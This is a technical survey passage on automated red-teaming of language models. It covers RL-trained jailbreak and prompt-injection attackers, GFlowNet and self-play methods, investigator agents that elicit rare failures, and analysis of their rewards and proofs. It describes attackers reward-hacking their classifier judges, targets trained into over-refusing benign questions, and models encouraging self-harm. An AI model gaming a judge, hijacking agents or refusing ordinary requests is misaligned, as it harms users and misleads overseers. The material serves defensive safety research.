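The jailbreak results clearly favour the new method. Plain reinforcement learning almost always succeeded but had hardly any variety, while the full method succeeded in 79% of attempts and varied its style far more. For injections, the evidence for training with several attempts is weaker. Its average style variety of 0.62 is within the spread between runs of the one-attempt version (0.56 ± 0.15). However, attackers trained with five attempts became more varied from one attempt to the next.

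Despite their jailbreak success rates, the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals and produced whatever the moderation classifier would flag. By the goals' own rules, the one-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time and the five-attempt attackers 3%. This worked because R_success averages the rule-based score and the classifier score, so a perfect classifier score alone earns half the maximum. Multiplying the two scores, as the researchers did with the other terms, would have made ignoring the goal less rewarding, but it might also have left the attacker with too few successes to learn from.

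The same classifier also judged attacks in both training and the final test, so exploiting any flaw in it that an attacker had learned would count as success in both. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reward hacking and report that results varied widely between runs and with small changes to the reward.

### Bonuses for novelty

The curiosity rewards in the table come from Hong and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from work on exploration in games and robotics. They add two kinds of term to the usual objective:

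maximise over π:  E[r(x) − β · log(π(x)/π0(x)) − λ · log π(x) + Σ λᵢ · Bᵢ(x)]

The third term is the entropy bonus. The Bᵢ are novelty bonuses that compare x with the attacks generated so far in training, one by word overlap and the other by cosine similarity. The bonus for an attack shrinks as the attacker repeats it, so an attack that was worth repeating early in training eventually becomes less rewarding than an untried one.

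Against GPT-2, a small early language model, the bonuses made attacks more varied without lowering the success rate. Against two instruction-following models, they also raised the success rate, probably because successful attacks were harder to find and wider exploration helped. Hong and colleagues also tried an earlier method that rewards varied replies from the target. It produced less varied attacks than the bonuses did, since an attacker can get different replies with prompts it has already used many times.

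An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier judged toxic from a version of LLaMA2. Meta had reported no toxic replies from that version on a standard test. Many of the 196 may be false alarms, because the four examples in the paper's main text are polite, confused refusals.

Beutel and colleagues' comparison raises another doubt about the curiosity attacker. Its success rate averaged 69% over three runs, with a spread of 42 percentage points around that average, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader even when the measures rated them as varied. Beutel and colleagues were testing a competing method, though, and may not have tuned it as well as their own. Hong and colleagues say that the weights of the bonuses need tuning and may depend on the model and the task.

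### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, change what the attacker aims for. They use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack earns twice as much as another, the attacker should write it twice as often, not all the time. The reward for a prompt x is

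R(x) = exp(E[log c(x)] / β) · π0(x)^(1/γ)

where c(x) is the judge's probability that the target's reply is toxic, and π0(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original language model. Training minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a number learned along with the policy. If this loss is zero for every x, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exact proportionality.

With γ = 1, this is the same kind of distribution as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of c(x) as the reward. But a standard policy-gradient method learns from prompts that the current attacker writes, so it cannot recover an attack that the attacker no longer produces, whereas the GFlowNet loss works for any prompt, including one saved weeks earlier. Lee and colleagues therefore mix stored prompts with new ones. If the attacker has become too unlikely to write a prompt that succeeded earlier, the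 loss raises that prompt's probability again.

Writing prompts in exact proportion to their reward isn't always desirable. Lee and colleagues give three prompts that the judge scored almost equally. The π0 term contributed −26 to the logarithm of the reward for the shortest prompt and −83 and −88 for the others, so an exactly proportional attacker would write the shortest more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Lowering β gives the judge's score more weight, but then the attacker tends to find gibberish that the judge wrongly scores highly. Lowering γ makes the prompts natural but harmless.

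Because good settings are hard to find, Lee and colleagues add a second stage. They keep every prompt from training that meets minimum scores for toxicity and naturalness, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate these prompts, giving each the same weight. This takes less than 5% of the total training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those from earlier methods on five targets, and that many also worked on models the attacker had not been trained against.

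*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied both stages to a newer target, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 8% after imitation of example attacks to 79%, and the average cosine similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which is still high. Ozcam and colleagues also trained attackers in English and Turkish. Against a Gemma model three times as large, the English attacks kept working, but the Turkish ones, which were more alike, lost much of their effect. They attribute this to the lack of variety, though the larger model may also handle Turkish better.

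### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop paying

Yun and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Lee and colleagues' method, found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on the weaknesses that are easiest to find. The prompts about home addresses came from one of them. In Active Attacks, they leave the attacker's objective alone and change the target:

1. Train the attacker for a fixed number of steps and save the prompts that succeed.
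2. Have the target write refusals to those prompts, by explicitly telling it to refuse, and train it on the results.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state, clear its stored prompts, and start again against the retrained target.

After the second step, the old attacks earn little reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. Resetting it removes the tendencies it learned in the previous round. The researchers ran five rounds, by which time the variety of attacks had stopped increasing, and trained the final defender on the pooled prompts from all five. The retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to the 22 hours 34 minutes of attacker training. The collection of defenders in *GPT-Red* is a related remedy.

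The main result compares two defenders, one trained on prompts from Active Attacks and the other on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the first defender, and attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the second. This shows that the prompts from Active Attacks covered nearly everything the GFlowNet attacker had found, while the GFlowNet prompts covered far less of what Active Attacks had found. The abstract of *Active Attacks*, in the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents the result as an improvement of more than 400 times. However, the two figures describe different attackers facing different defenders, and the ratio is so large mainly because the smaller figure is close to zero.

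The prompts also worked as training data for other models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 of them by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained model resisted 99.3% of attacks from all the methods they compared, versus 70.5% when they trained it on GFlowNet prompts instead.

These attacks came from attackers that had already finished training. The comparisons don't include the harder test of training new attackers specifically against the defended models. In Go, defenders often beat earlier attackers and then lost to new ones trained this way. The method also trains the target to refuse any prompt that once produced a bad reply, including some that a chatbot should be able to answer, such as whether it is wrong to want to hurt people. The researchers checked general ability on six benchmarks, which test knowledge and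 reasoning but not over-refusal.

### Attackers for goals not seen in training

A company may start to worry about a new kind of failure before it has a judge for it or time to train a new attacker. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attacker that takes its goal as a written instruction. Like Beutel and colleagues, the Nvidia team has a large language model write the grading rules. The same model writes specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request. Together, these produced 36,220 different training instructions.

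The attacker, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, receives one of three rewards. It gets the lowest if its output contains no readable attack, slightly more for a readable attack that fails, and much more for one that succeeds. The attacker learns the right format from the middle reward even while the target resists every attack. The reward has no term for variety, so variety has to come from the instructions.

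The researchers took the goals for the final test from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for security weaknesses. They kept some goals out of training and scored attacks on them with garak's own detectors, which the attacker had never faced. This guards against giving credit to an attacker that has only learned to fool its training judge. The trained attackers still did better on these goals than the same model without training, which was already fairly effective because the instructions are so detailed.

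In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) leave the attacker's network unchanged and build a system that learns which instructions to give it. The system combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. With two tactics per request, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. A network with only a few thousand parameters predicts which combinations are likely to succeed and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so that the system keeps trying unfamiliar ones. The system never reuses a combination that has worked.

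Across 10,000 attempts against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. Learned choices succeeded 15.5% of the time with a setting that favoured exploration and 45% with one that favoured what had already worked. The method searches documented attacks far more thoroughly than an attacker that invents its own, but it depends on people having documented the useful tactics.

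### More attacks, weaker defence

In a November 2026 study, He and colleagues tested whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence. They used RL-Hammer and PISmith to attack the same AI agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each set of injections and tested both copies on 40 new tasks against three unfamiliar attack methods, two of which revised their injections over about 250 tries.

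The most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11. The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with training by imitation. They also added PIPETTE, their own attacker.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
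| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks hijacked after imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was large. The other three were only one or two tasks. The researchers also deliberately made the test hard by choosing 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

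He and colleagues think the extra injections were mostly repeats. PISmith reduces its entropy bonus once attacks succeed often enough, so it explores less just after finding something that works. To check, they had a language model describe how each injection diverts the agent, for instance by claiming that the user's task is already finished. They turned the descriptions into embeddings and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could reproduce them all, with each description using only a few. This means minimising

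½ · ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · ‖Γ‖₁

where the columns of X are the descriptions, those of D are the basic strategies, and Γ says how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term measures the error and the second penalises using many strategies at once. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully the strategies in D explain a new attack.

If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its collection should explain unfamiliar attacks better as training goes on. On the Qwen model, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps. PIPETTE reached about 0.60. It pays the attacker an additional reward of

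success × (1 − explained)

where "success" is 1 or 0 and "explained" is the rating. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, and a successful one earns little if known strategies account for it. PIPETTE updates the set of strategies during training but keeps the old ones, so the attacker cannot profit by returning to them later.

PIPETTE collected the most injections and produced the strongest defence in every comparison, so a large collection doesn't in itself weaken the defence. Repetition plausibly caused PISmith's weaker result, but the evidence is incomplete. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that it was the only cause, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. Another possible factor is that the Qwen agent trained on RL-Hammer's injections completed only 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the one trained on PISmith's,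 and an agent that does less gives an attacker less to hijack. This can't explain the Llama results after reinforcement learning, where the agent trained on PISmith's injections was less useful and slightly easier to hijack.

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. The revising attacks hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks on each of the three models that faced them. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and repair, which cannot reveal weaknesses that first appear in the repaired agent.

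## Searching for rare bad behaviour with ordinary-looking prompts

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate attacks, but chatbots also behave badly when nobody is trying to make them, for example by encouraging self-harm when a user in distress asks for advice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains attackers, which it calls investigator agents, to find such failures before users do. An investigator takes a plain-language description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to elicit it, preferably one that an ordinary person might type. Training an investigator is hard when the behaviour is rare, because almost no prompt earns a reward.

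### How an investigator learns

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigators against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the simplest form of the task, the researchers specify an exact reply y, and the investigator looks for a prompt x that makes the target likely to give it. Training has three stages:

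1. The target answers a large collection of prompts, and the investigator learns to guess each prompt from the reply. Getting a reply from a prompt is easy, so this is a cheap source of examples for the harder problem of working backwards. The investigator learns to write prompts on the right topic, but they seldom produce the exact reply.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each reply. The researchers compare them in pairs, preferring the prompt that makes the reply more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the investigator towards the preferred prompts. It approximates KL-penalised reinforcement learning without a separate reward model.
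3. The researchers repeat the second stage with the reward log p(y | x) − λ · log π_old(x | y), where p is the target and π_old is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. Prompts that those investigators would readily have written now earn less.

The third stage was necessary because investigators trained by DPO often just asked the target to repeat the text. In a test on passages of web text, combining four rounds raised the entropy of the prompts from 0.40 to 1.43. The best prompts worked slightly better than the best from DPO alone, but the average prompt worked less well.

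For behaviours described in words, Li and colleagues split the task in two. One model writes a reply that fits the description, and a second finds a prompt that elicits that reply from the target model. Training a single model directly on the judge's score gave no improvement over the first stage. The split probably helps because the target model gives any particular text some probability, however small, so failed prompts can still be compared by how probable they make the chosen reply.

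The researchers tested the method on 3,600 false claims from a collection of common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour from a psychiatric manual. At least one of 25 prompts worked for 85% of the false claims and 81% of the disturbed behaviours. An investigator with only the first stage of training reached 82% and 76%, so most of these behaviours were not rare. One successful prompt was an ordinary question about how matadors provoke bulls, and the target's answer supported the myth that the colour red angers them. In another, the user claimed to be turning into a vampire and the target played along. The researchers present this as a hallucination, but it reads more like shared fiction.

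### Keeping the prompts realistic

Li and colleagues' full objective is

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · H(π) − β₂ · H(π, p)

The last two terms are the entropy and cross-entropy from the KL penalty, each with its own weight. The target serves as the reference model. PISmith drops the cross-entropy, but Li and colleagues keep it because they want prompts that people can read.

The examples in the first stage also affect how the prompts sound. For jailbreaks, the researchers used real conversations between people and chatbots, some of which may have contained jailbreaks people had invented. When they used artificial conversations instead, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama. But its prompts no longer worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the prompts from the investigator trained on real conversations had succeeded on 26% of requests. That first investigator had probably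 learned some of its more widely effective tricks from people.

Fluent prompts can still be hostile. Several of the successful jailbreaks told the target to play a villain, which few users would do by accident. A stricter method is to have a second judge read the prompt. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give the lowest possible score to any prompt that fails this check, whatever the reply. Such a judge could enforce any written rule, such as a ban on the user asking for the bad behaviour, and the investigator can then search for gaps in the rule.

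### Why the reward is nearly always zero

Suppose every prompt an investigator writes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour. If the investigator is trained with GRPO on groups of 64 prompts, with one reply to each, 99.4% of groups will contain no success and so provide no training signal.

Burzyński and colleagues studied eight behaviours, four on each of two targets, that had never appeared in about 5,100 attempts each. All involved giving detailed instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, but even then about 96% of groups would contain no success. Graded scores help only if some failures score higher than others, and flat refusals all score zero.

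### Deriving the propensity bound

In its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, Transluce introduced the solution of taking replies from a second model that readily shows the behaviour, then correcting for the difference between that model and the target. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann calls the second model a proposal model. It can be a version of the target steered towards the behaviour.

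Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target gives the reply y to the prompt x, and q(y | x) the same probability for the proposal model. The judge's score S(x, y) is zero for a reply that fully shows the behaviour and negative for any other, and λ > 0 sets how much the score matters. Define

F(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · exp(λS(x, y))

A reply that fully shows the behaviour counts as 1 in this sum, and a reply with a very low score counts as almost 0. F(x) is therefore roughly the probability that the target shows the behaviour, with some credit for partial cases.

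Next, multiply and divide each term by q(y | x). The sum becomes an average over replies from the proposal model:

F(x) = E_q[ (p(y | x) / q(y | x)) · exp(λS(x, y)) ]

Feng and colleagues used the same importance weighting for crash rates. If the proposal model never gives some of the bad replies, the right side is smaller than F(x), so it is still a lower bound.

Finally, take logarithms. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

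log F(x) ≥ E_q[ λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ]

The right side is the propensity bound. To estimate it, the trainer samples a reply from the proposal model, has the judge score it, and calculates the probability of the same reply under the target. The target never has to produce the bad reply itself. However, the trainer needs the target's probabilities for a given text. These are easy to get for open-weight models, but companies seldom provide them for closed ones.

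### A small example

Suppose there are two possible bad replies, A and B, and that the proposal model gives each of them half the time. The judge gives both a score of zero, so only the probabilities matter. For the first prompt in the table, the bound is

½ · log(0.00006 / 0.5) + ½ · log(0.00004 / 0.5) = ½ · (−9.03 − 9.43) = −9.23

which corresponds to a probability of 0.000098. The true probability is 0.0001.

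| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives reply A | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |
| Target gives reply B | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| Logarithm of the total | −9.21 | −6.91 |
| Propensity bound | −9.23 | −6.93 |
| Chance of a bad reply in 64 samples from the target | 0.6% | 6.2% |

Ordinary sampling would usually give both prompts a reward of zero. The bound gives the second prompt a reward 2.3 higher than the first prompt's, so the investigator learns to write prompts like the second long before sampling produces a failure from the target.

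The bound is close here because the proposal model's bad replies resemble the target's. Suppose instead that the proposal model gives A half the time and otherwise words the bad reply so oddly that the target would produce it with probability 10⁻¹². The bound for the first prompt then drops to about −18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.000000015, although the target is no safer. A low bound is therefore not evidence of safety. Long replies make this worse, because small differences in the probability of each word add up. If the target assigns each of 200 words a probability 10% lower than the proposal model does, the reward falls by 21.

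Once the target begins to fail on its own, its replies become useful too. Burzyński and colleagues describe a later version from Transluce that samples one reply from the target and one from the proposal model, takes the larger of the two rewards, and subtracts log 2. Each reward is the logarithm of an estimate that averages F(x), or less if the proposal model misses some bad replies. Half the larger of two positive numbers is at most their mean, so subtracting log 2 keeps the result a lower bound.

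Another way to make a rare behaviour more common is to exaggerate the difference between a model's next-word scores before and after its final training. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* does this to bring out rare behaviours that the training introduced. In principle, the altered model could serve as the proposal model.

### What the bound found, and an independent test

Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In a summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce reports previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann describes a case in which the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user asking for help, and Qwen recommended a specific form of self-injury.

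Burzyński and colleagues compared the bound with two other ways of training an investigator. One is direct reinforcement learning against the target. The other, their own method, starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and restores its refusals step by step as the investigator succeeds. They trained some investigators on one behaviour each and others on eight behaviours together, then tested the second group on 39 new behaviours.

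| | Direct training | Propensity bound | Gradual restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour at a time: cases with over 1% success, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Eight together: success on new behaviours, Gemma 4 | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| Eight together: success on new behaviours, gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 63% | 54% |

The bound worked best when the investigator trained on several behaviours, probably because it learned skills on easier behaviours that it could use on harder ones. When trained on a single behaviour, the investigator often kept refusing to write the prompts. For one behaviour, the researchers removed these refusals before training, but only one of three runs succeeded.

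The method was also sensitive to its settings. Of 17 combinations the researchers tried on a different behaviour, one succeeded in 20% of attempts, another in about 1%, and the rest never succeeded. Their proposal model differed from the one Transluce had used for similar requests, so the single-behaviour failures may not apply to every version of the method.

### A catalogue of strange behaviour

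*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is Transluce's catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. A single user message can trigger each pattern. The team searched by evolving prompts with access to the model's internals and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. They then sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates range from 1% of replies to nearly all of them.

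Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as making up a name for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about a moral dilemma. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. In one of the most serious cases, a Qwen model encouraged suicide when a seriously ill user asked how to relieve the strain on their family, though the reply also gave a crisis line.

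The search also exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. An early version of the instructions counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. The researchers had people label the transcripts the search found, and revised the instructions until the judge agreed with the human labels. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under test.

### Hostile users and ordinary users

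How much realism matters depends on who could cause the failure. For dangerous instructions, the main concern is the best prompt a determined person can find, even if nobody would come across it by accident. That person can search for days, may need to succeed only once, and can share the prompt with others.

Harm to ordinary users also depends on how often they send the prompts that cause bad replies. Suppose that prompts of a certain kind produce a bad reply 1% of the time, and that the model answers a billion prompts a day. If one prompt in ten million is of that kind, the model will give about one bad reply a day. If only one in a trillion is, it will give about one every 270 years. WeirdChat's rates measure only how often the model fails once somebody has sent the prompt.

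Rahn, Qi and colleagues object in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) that optimising prompts produces text that real users are unlikely to write. This can be true even of prompts that read naturally. In the grout example, the user describes the cleaning in phrases that also have a sexual meaning. A person could write them innocently, but a search for prompts that draw sexual replies will favour such double meanings.

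On the other hand, almost any exact fifty-word message is unlikely, including the ones that real people send. A better test is whether the failure persists when the wording and details change. Users will probably never see a model encourage suicide if it does so only after one peculiar combination of phrases, but some certainly will if it does so for many people who describe themselves as a burden. Schwettmann's team has begun to vary the features of a prompt one at a time to see which matter. Rahn and colleagues search for categories of query, rather than single prompts, that are broad enough to occur in real use but specific enough to cause failures reliably.

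Some failures happen without an unusual prompt. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes take unsafe or harmful actions when they encounter everyday errors, such as a missing file or a web page that won't load. Testers can look for these failures by simulating the errors, without writing a hostile message.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes an automated auditor that revises its conversational strategy between rounds, combined with a method that tilts the target model's choice of words towards the behaviour being tested. Together, they found more of the behaviour than the ordinary auditor in 30 of 32 pairings of model and behaviour, and changed the models' safety rankings. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. The replies were at least as probable under the target model as those the ordinary auditor elicited.

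Estimating how often users would meet a behaviour requires knowing something about what they write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes a probability distribution over prompts in advance, then estimates how often a severe reply would occur under it. The researchers tested this on ten open-weight models. The estimates agreed closely with plain random sampling where the researchers could compare the two, but they have not validated the method for much rarer behaviours. Schwettmann acknowledges that investigators don't show how likely their situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real conversations where available, or building realistic simulated users.

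## One model that plays both attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

Most of the language-model attackers described so far trained against a frozen target, which developers repaired afterwards, if at all. Once the target is repaired, the attacker's skills are fitted to an outdated version of it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker and defender at the same time, using a single language model for both. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as the attacker, answers it as the defender, and learns from both roles.

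The researchers used one model partly because two would need about twice the memory. They also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots. A training run took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. Self-play took a little under 50% longer than training the defender alone, because the attacker has to write new requests during training.

### A round of the game

The starting requests, or seeds, come from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 of them, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones resemble harmful ones in form. For example, one seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public government files. A round has five steps:

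1. The model receives a seed and an instruction to act as the attacker. It has to disguise a harmful seed without changing its purpose, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
2. The model reasons in a private section of its output, then writes the new request.
3. The same model, now acting as the defender, receives only the new request. It also reasons privately before it replies.
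4. A classifier called WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, makes three yes-or-no judgements: whether the new request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The training program turns these judgements into a reward for each role and uses both rewards to update the one network.

Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests. The defender never sees the attacker's reasoning, which would reveal whether the request was a trick. It has to judge a request by its text, as it would with a real user.

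### Who gains from each outcome

The reward has four terms. The first two have opposite signs for the attacker and defender, so this part of the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | +h if the reply is harmless, −h if it is harmful | The opposite |
| Refusal | +f for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, −f for the reverse | The opposite |
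| Format | A bonus for separating reasoning from answer correctly, a penalty otherwise | The same, for its own text |
| Faithfulness | None | A bonus if the new request is harmful or harmless as the seed was, a penalty if that changed |

The paper gives the weights only as symbols. With h and f both set to 1 and the last two terms left out, the main outcomes are as follows.

| Request | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
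|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The defender can also answer a harmful request harmlessly without refusing, for example by giving general safety advice. That earns +1 − 1 = 0, less than a plain refusal. For harmful requests, the refusal term therefore encourages blanket refusals over nuanced replies, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues say it should do.

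The harmless seeds are meant to keep the defender from refusing everything. A defender that always refuses earns 2p on average, where p is the share of requests that are harmful. If every request is harmful, this is the maximum reward of 2, so training gives the defender no incentive to learn anything else. If half are harmless, constant refusal earns only 1, while refusing only the harmful requests earns 2. The attacker's rewriting makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart by their wording, so the defender has to judge them by what the user is asking for.

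The faithfulness term keeps this mixture in place. An attacker can earn +2 from a harmful request but at best 0 from a harmless one, so it has an incentive to make every seed harmful. The defender would then see few harmless disguised requests and could again do well by refusing everything suspicious. The attacker seems to have made most requests harmful when Liu and colleagues trained it alone against a frozen defender. The share of new requests that matched their seeds fell to about 50%, the level expected if every request were harmful. The reward for beating a defender that never improved apparently outweighed the penalty for not matching the seed.

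### Why each role needs its own average

Self-RedTeam uses a policy-gradient method called Re++ (short for REINFORCE++), with a small KL penalty of β = 0.01. Like GRPO, it compares each reward with an average and divides by a standard deviation. Re++ normally takes these from the whole batch, but Liu and colleagues calculate them separately for attacker and defender:

normalised advantage = (advantage − mean for that role) / (standard deviation for that role)

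Suppose the attacker fails in three rounds out of four. Its rewards are −2, −2, −2 and +2, and the defender's are +2, +2, +2 and −2. The mean over both roles is always zero because one player's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't reflect how well either role usually does. Dividing by the standard deviation of 2 gives the attacker +1 for its successful request and −1 for each failure.

The attacker's own mean is −1 and its standard deviation is about 1.73. Normalising with these figures gives the success +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The rare successful attack now has three times as much influence as any one failure, and the defender's rare mistake has three times as much as any one successful defence. This matters more as the defender improves and successful attacks become scarcer. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation particularly important for good performance.

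### The safety theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. A reward model scores each pair of request and reply. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues show that at any such equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible request, including those the attacker never sends.

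The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that at an equilibrium there is some request to which the defender gives an unsafe reply.
2. The attacker could send that request every time, and the average score would be −1. At an equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would raise the average score to 0.
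4. The defender can therefore gain by changing alone, so this was not an equilibrium.

The argument is valid and requires very few assumptions. It doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is or what kind of network plays the game. But it proves less about a trained chatbot than the theorem's wording suggests.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Step 3 works because the defender can always refuse safely. For the same reason, the theorem cannot rule out a useless defender. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that constant refusal can be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests on which no reply can score above zero, the defender gains nothing by answering, and as long as it refuses, the attacker can't push its score below zero. There is also an equilibrium with an ideal defender, which helps whenever it safely can. The theorem applies equally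 to both, so reaching an equilibrium would not show that the model was useful.

"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward model. If WildGuard fails to detect some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still cause it. Training won't correct this, because the attacker gets no reward for provoking undetected harm.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given request, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the same argument shows only that the *average* score for each request is at least zero. A defender might give an unsafe reply to some request 10% of the time, scoring −1, and score 0.5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.35. An attacker that can hold the score to zero with other requests has no reason to send this one, so the defender can still give the unsafe reply 10% of the time at equilibrium.

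Another difficulty is that the real game has the extra reward terms for format and faithfulness, which are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which policies the players may use. For instance, the attacker must remain able to write harmless requests, and the defender must not refuse them. The remaining reward is zero-sum, and they say the theorem then applies unchanged.

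However, the defender in step 3 refuses everything, which these rules forbid. The attacker in step 2, which sends the same harmful request every time, may break them too. Part of the proof can be repaired by replacing the step 3 defender with one that refuses harmful requests and safely answers all harmless ones. But then the proof has to assume that such a defender exists, and building one is the purpose of the training. The theorem also assumes that every unsafe reply earns the defender −1, but in the implemented game a harmful answer to a harmless request earns −h + f, which with equal weights is 0, the same as for refusing.

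In practice the training program can't forbid a policy, so it penalises violations. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough penalty brings the solution close to that of the game with strict rules. Nearly all the defender's replies were harmless by the end of training, which they take as a sign that their penalty was large enough. The attacker-only runs suggest that the same kind of penalty can be too small.

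Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one, a limitation noted in the appendix. Two learners can instead go in circles, like rock-paper-scissors players who each keep switching to beat the other's last move. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) write that the "putative" failure of simple self-play in games with hidden information led researchers to develop many alternatives over the past decade. They re-examine that failure, so it isn't a settled objection to Self-RedTeam, but nobody has shown that this game converges. A near-perfect record against its own attacker doesn't show convergence either, because the defended Go programs had similar records before new attackers beat them.

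### More varied attacks

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. For the abliterated model, they report that self-play attacks were 21.8% more diverse, by embedding distance, than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. Much of that gap arose because the other attacker's attacks became less varied during training. The self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those of the untrained Llama model.

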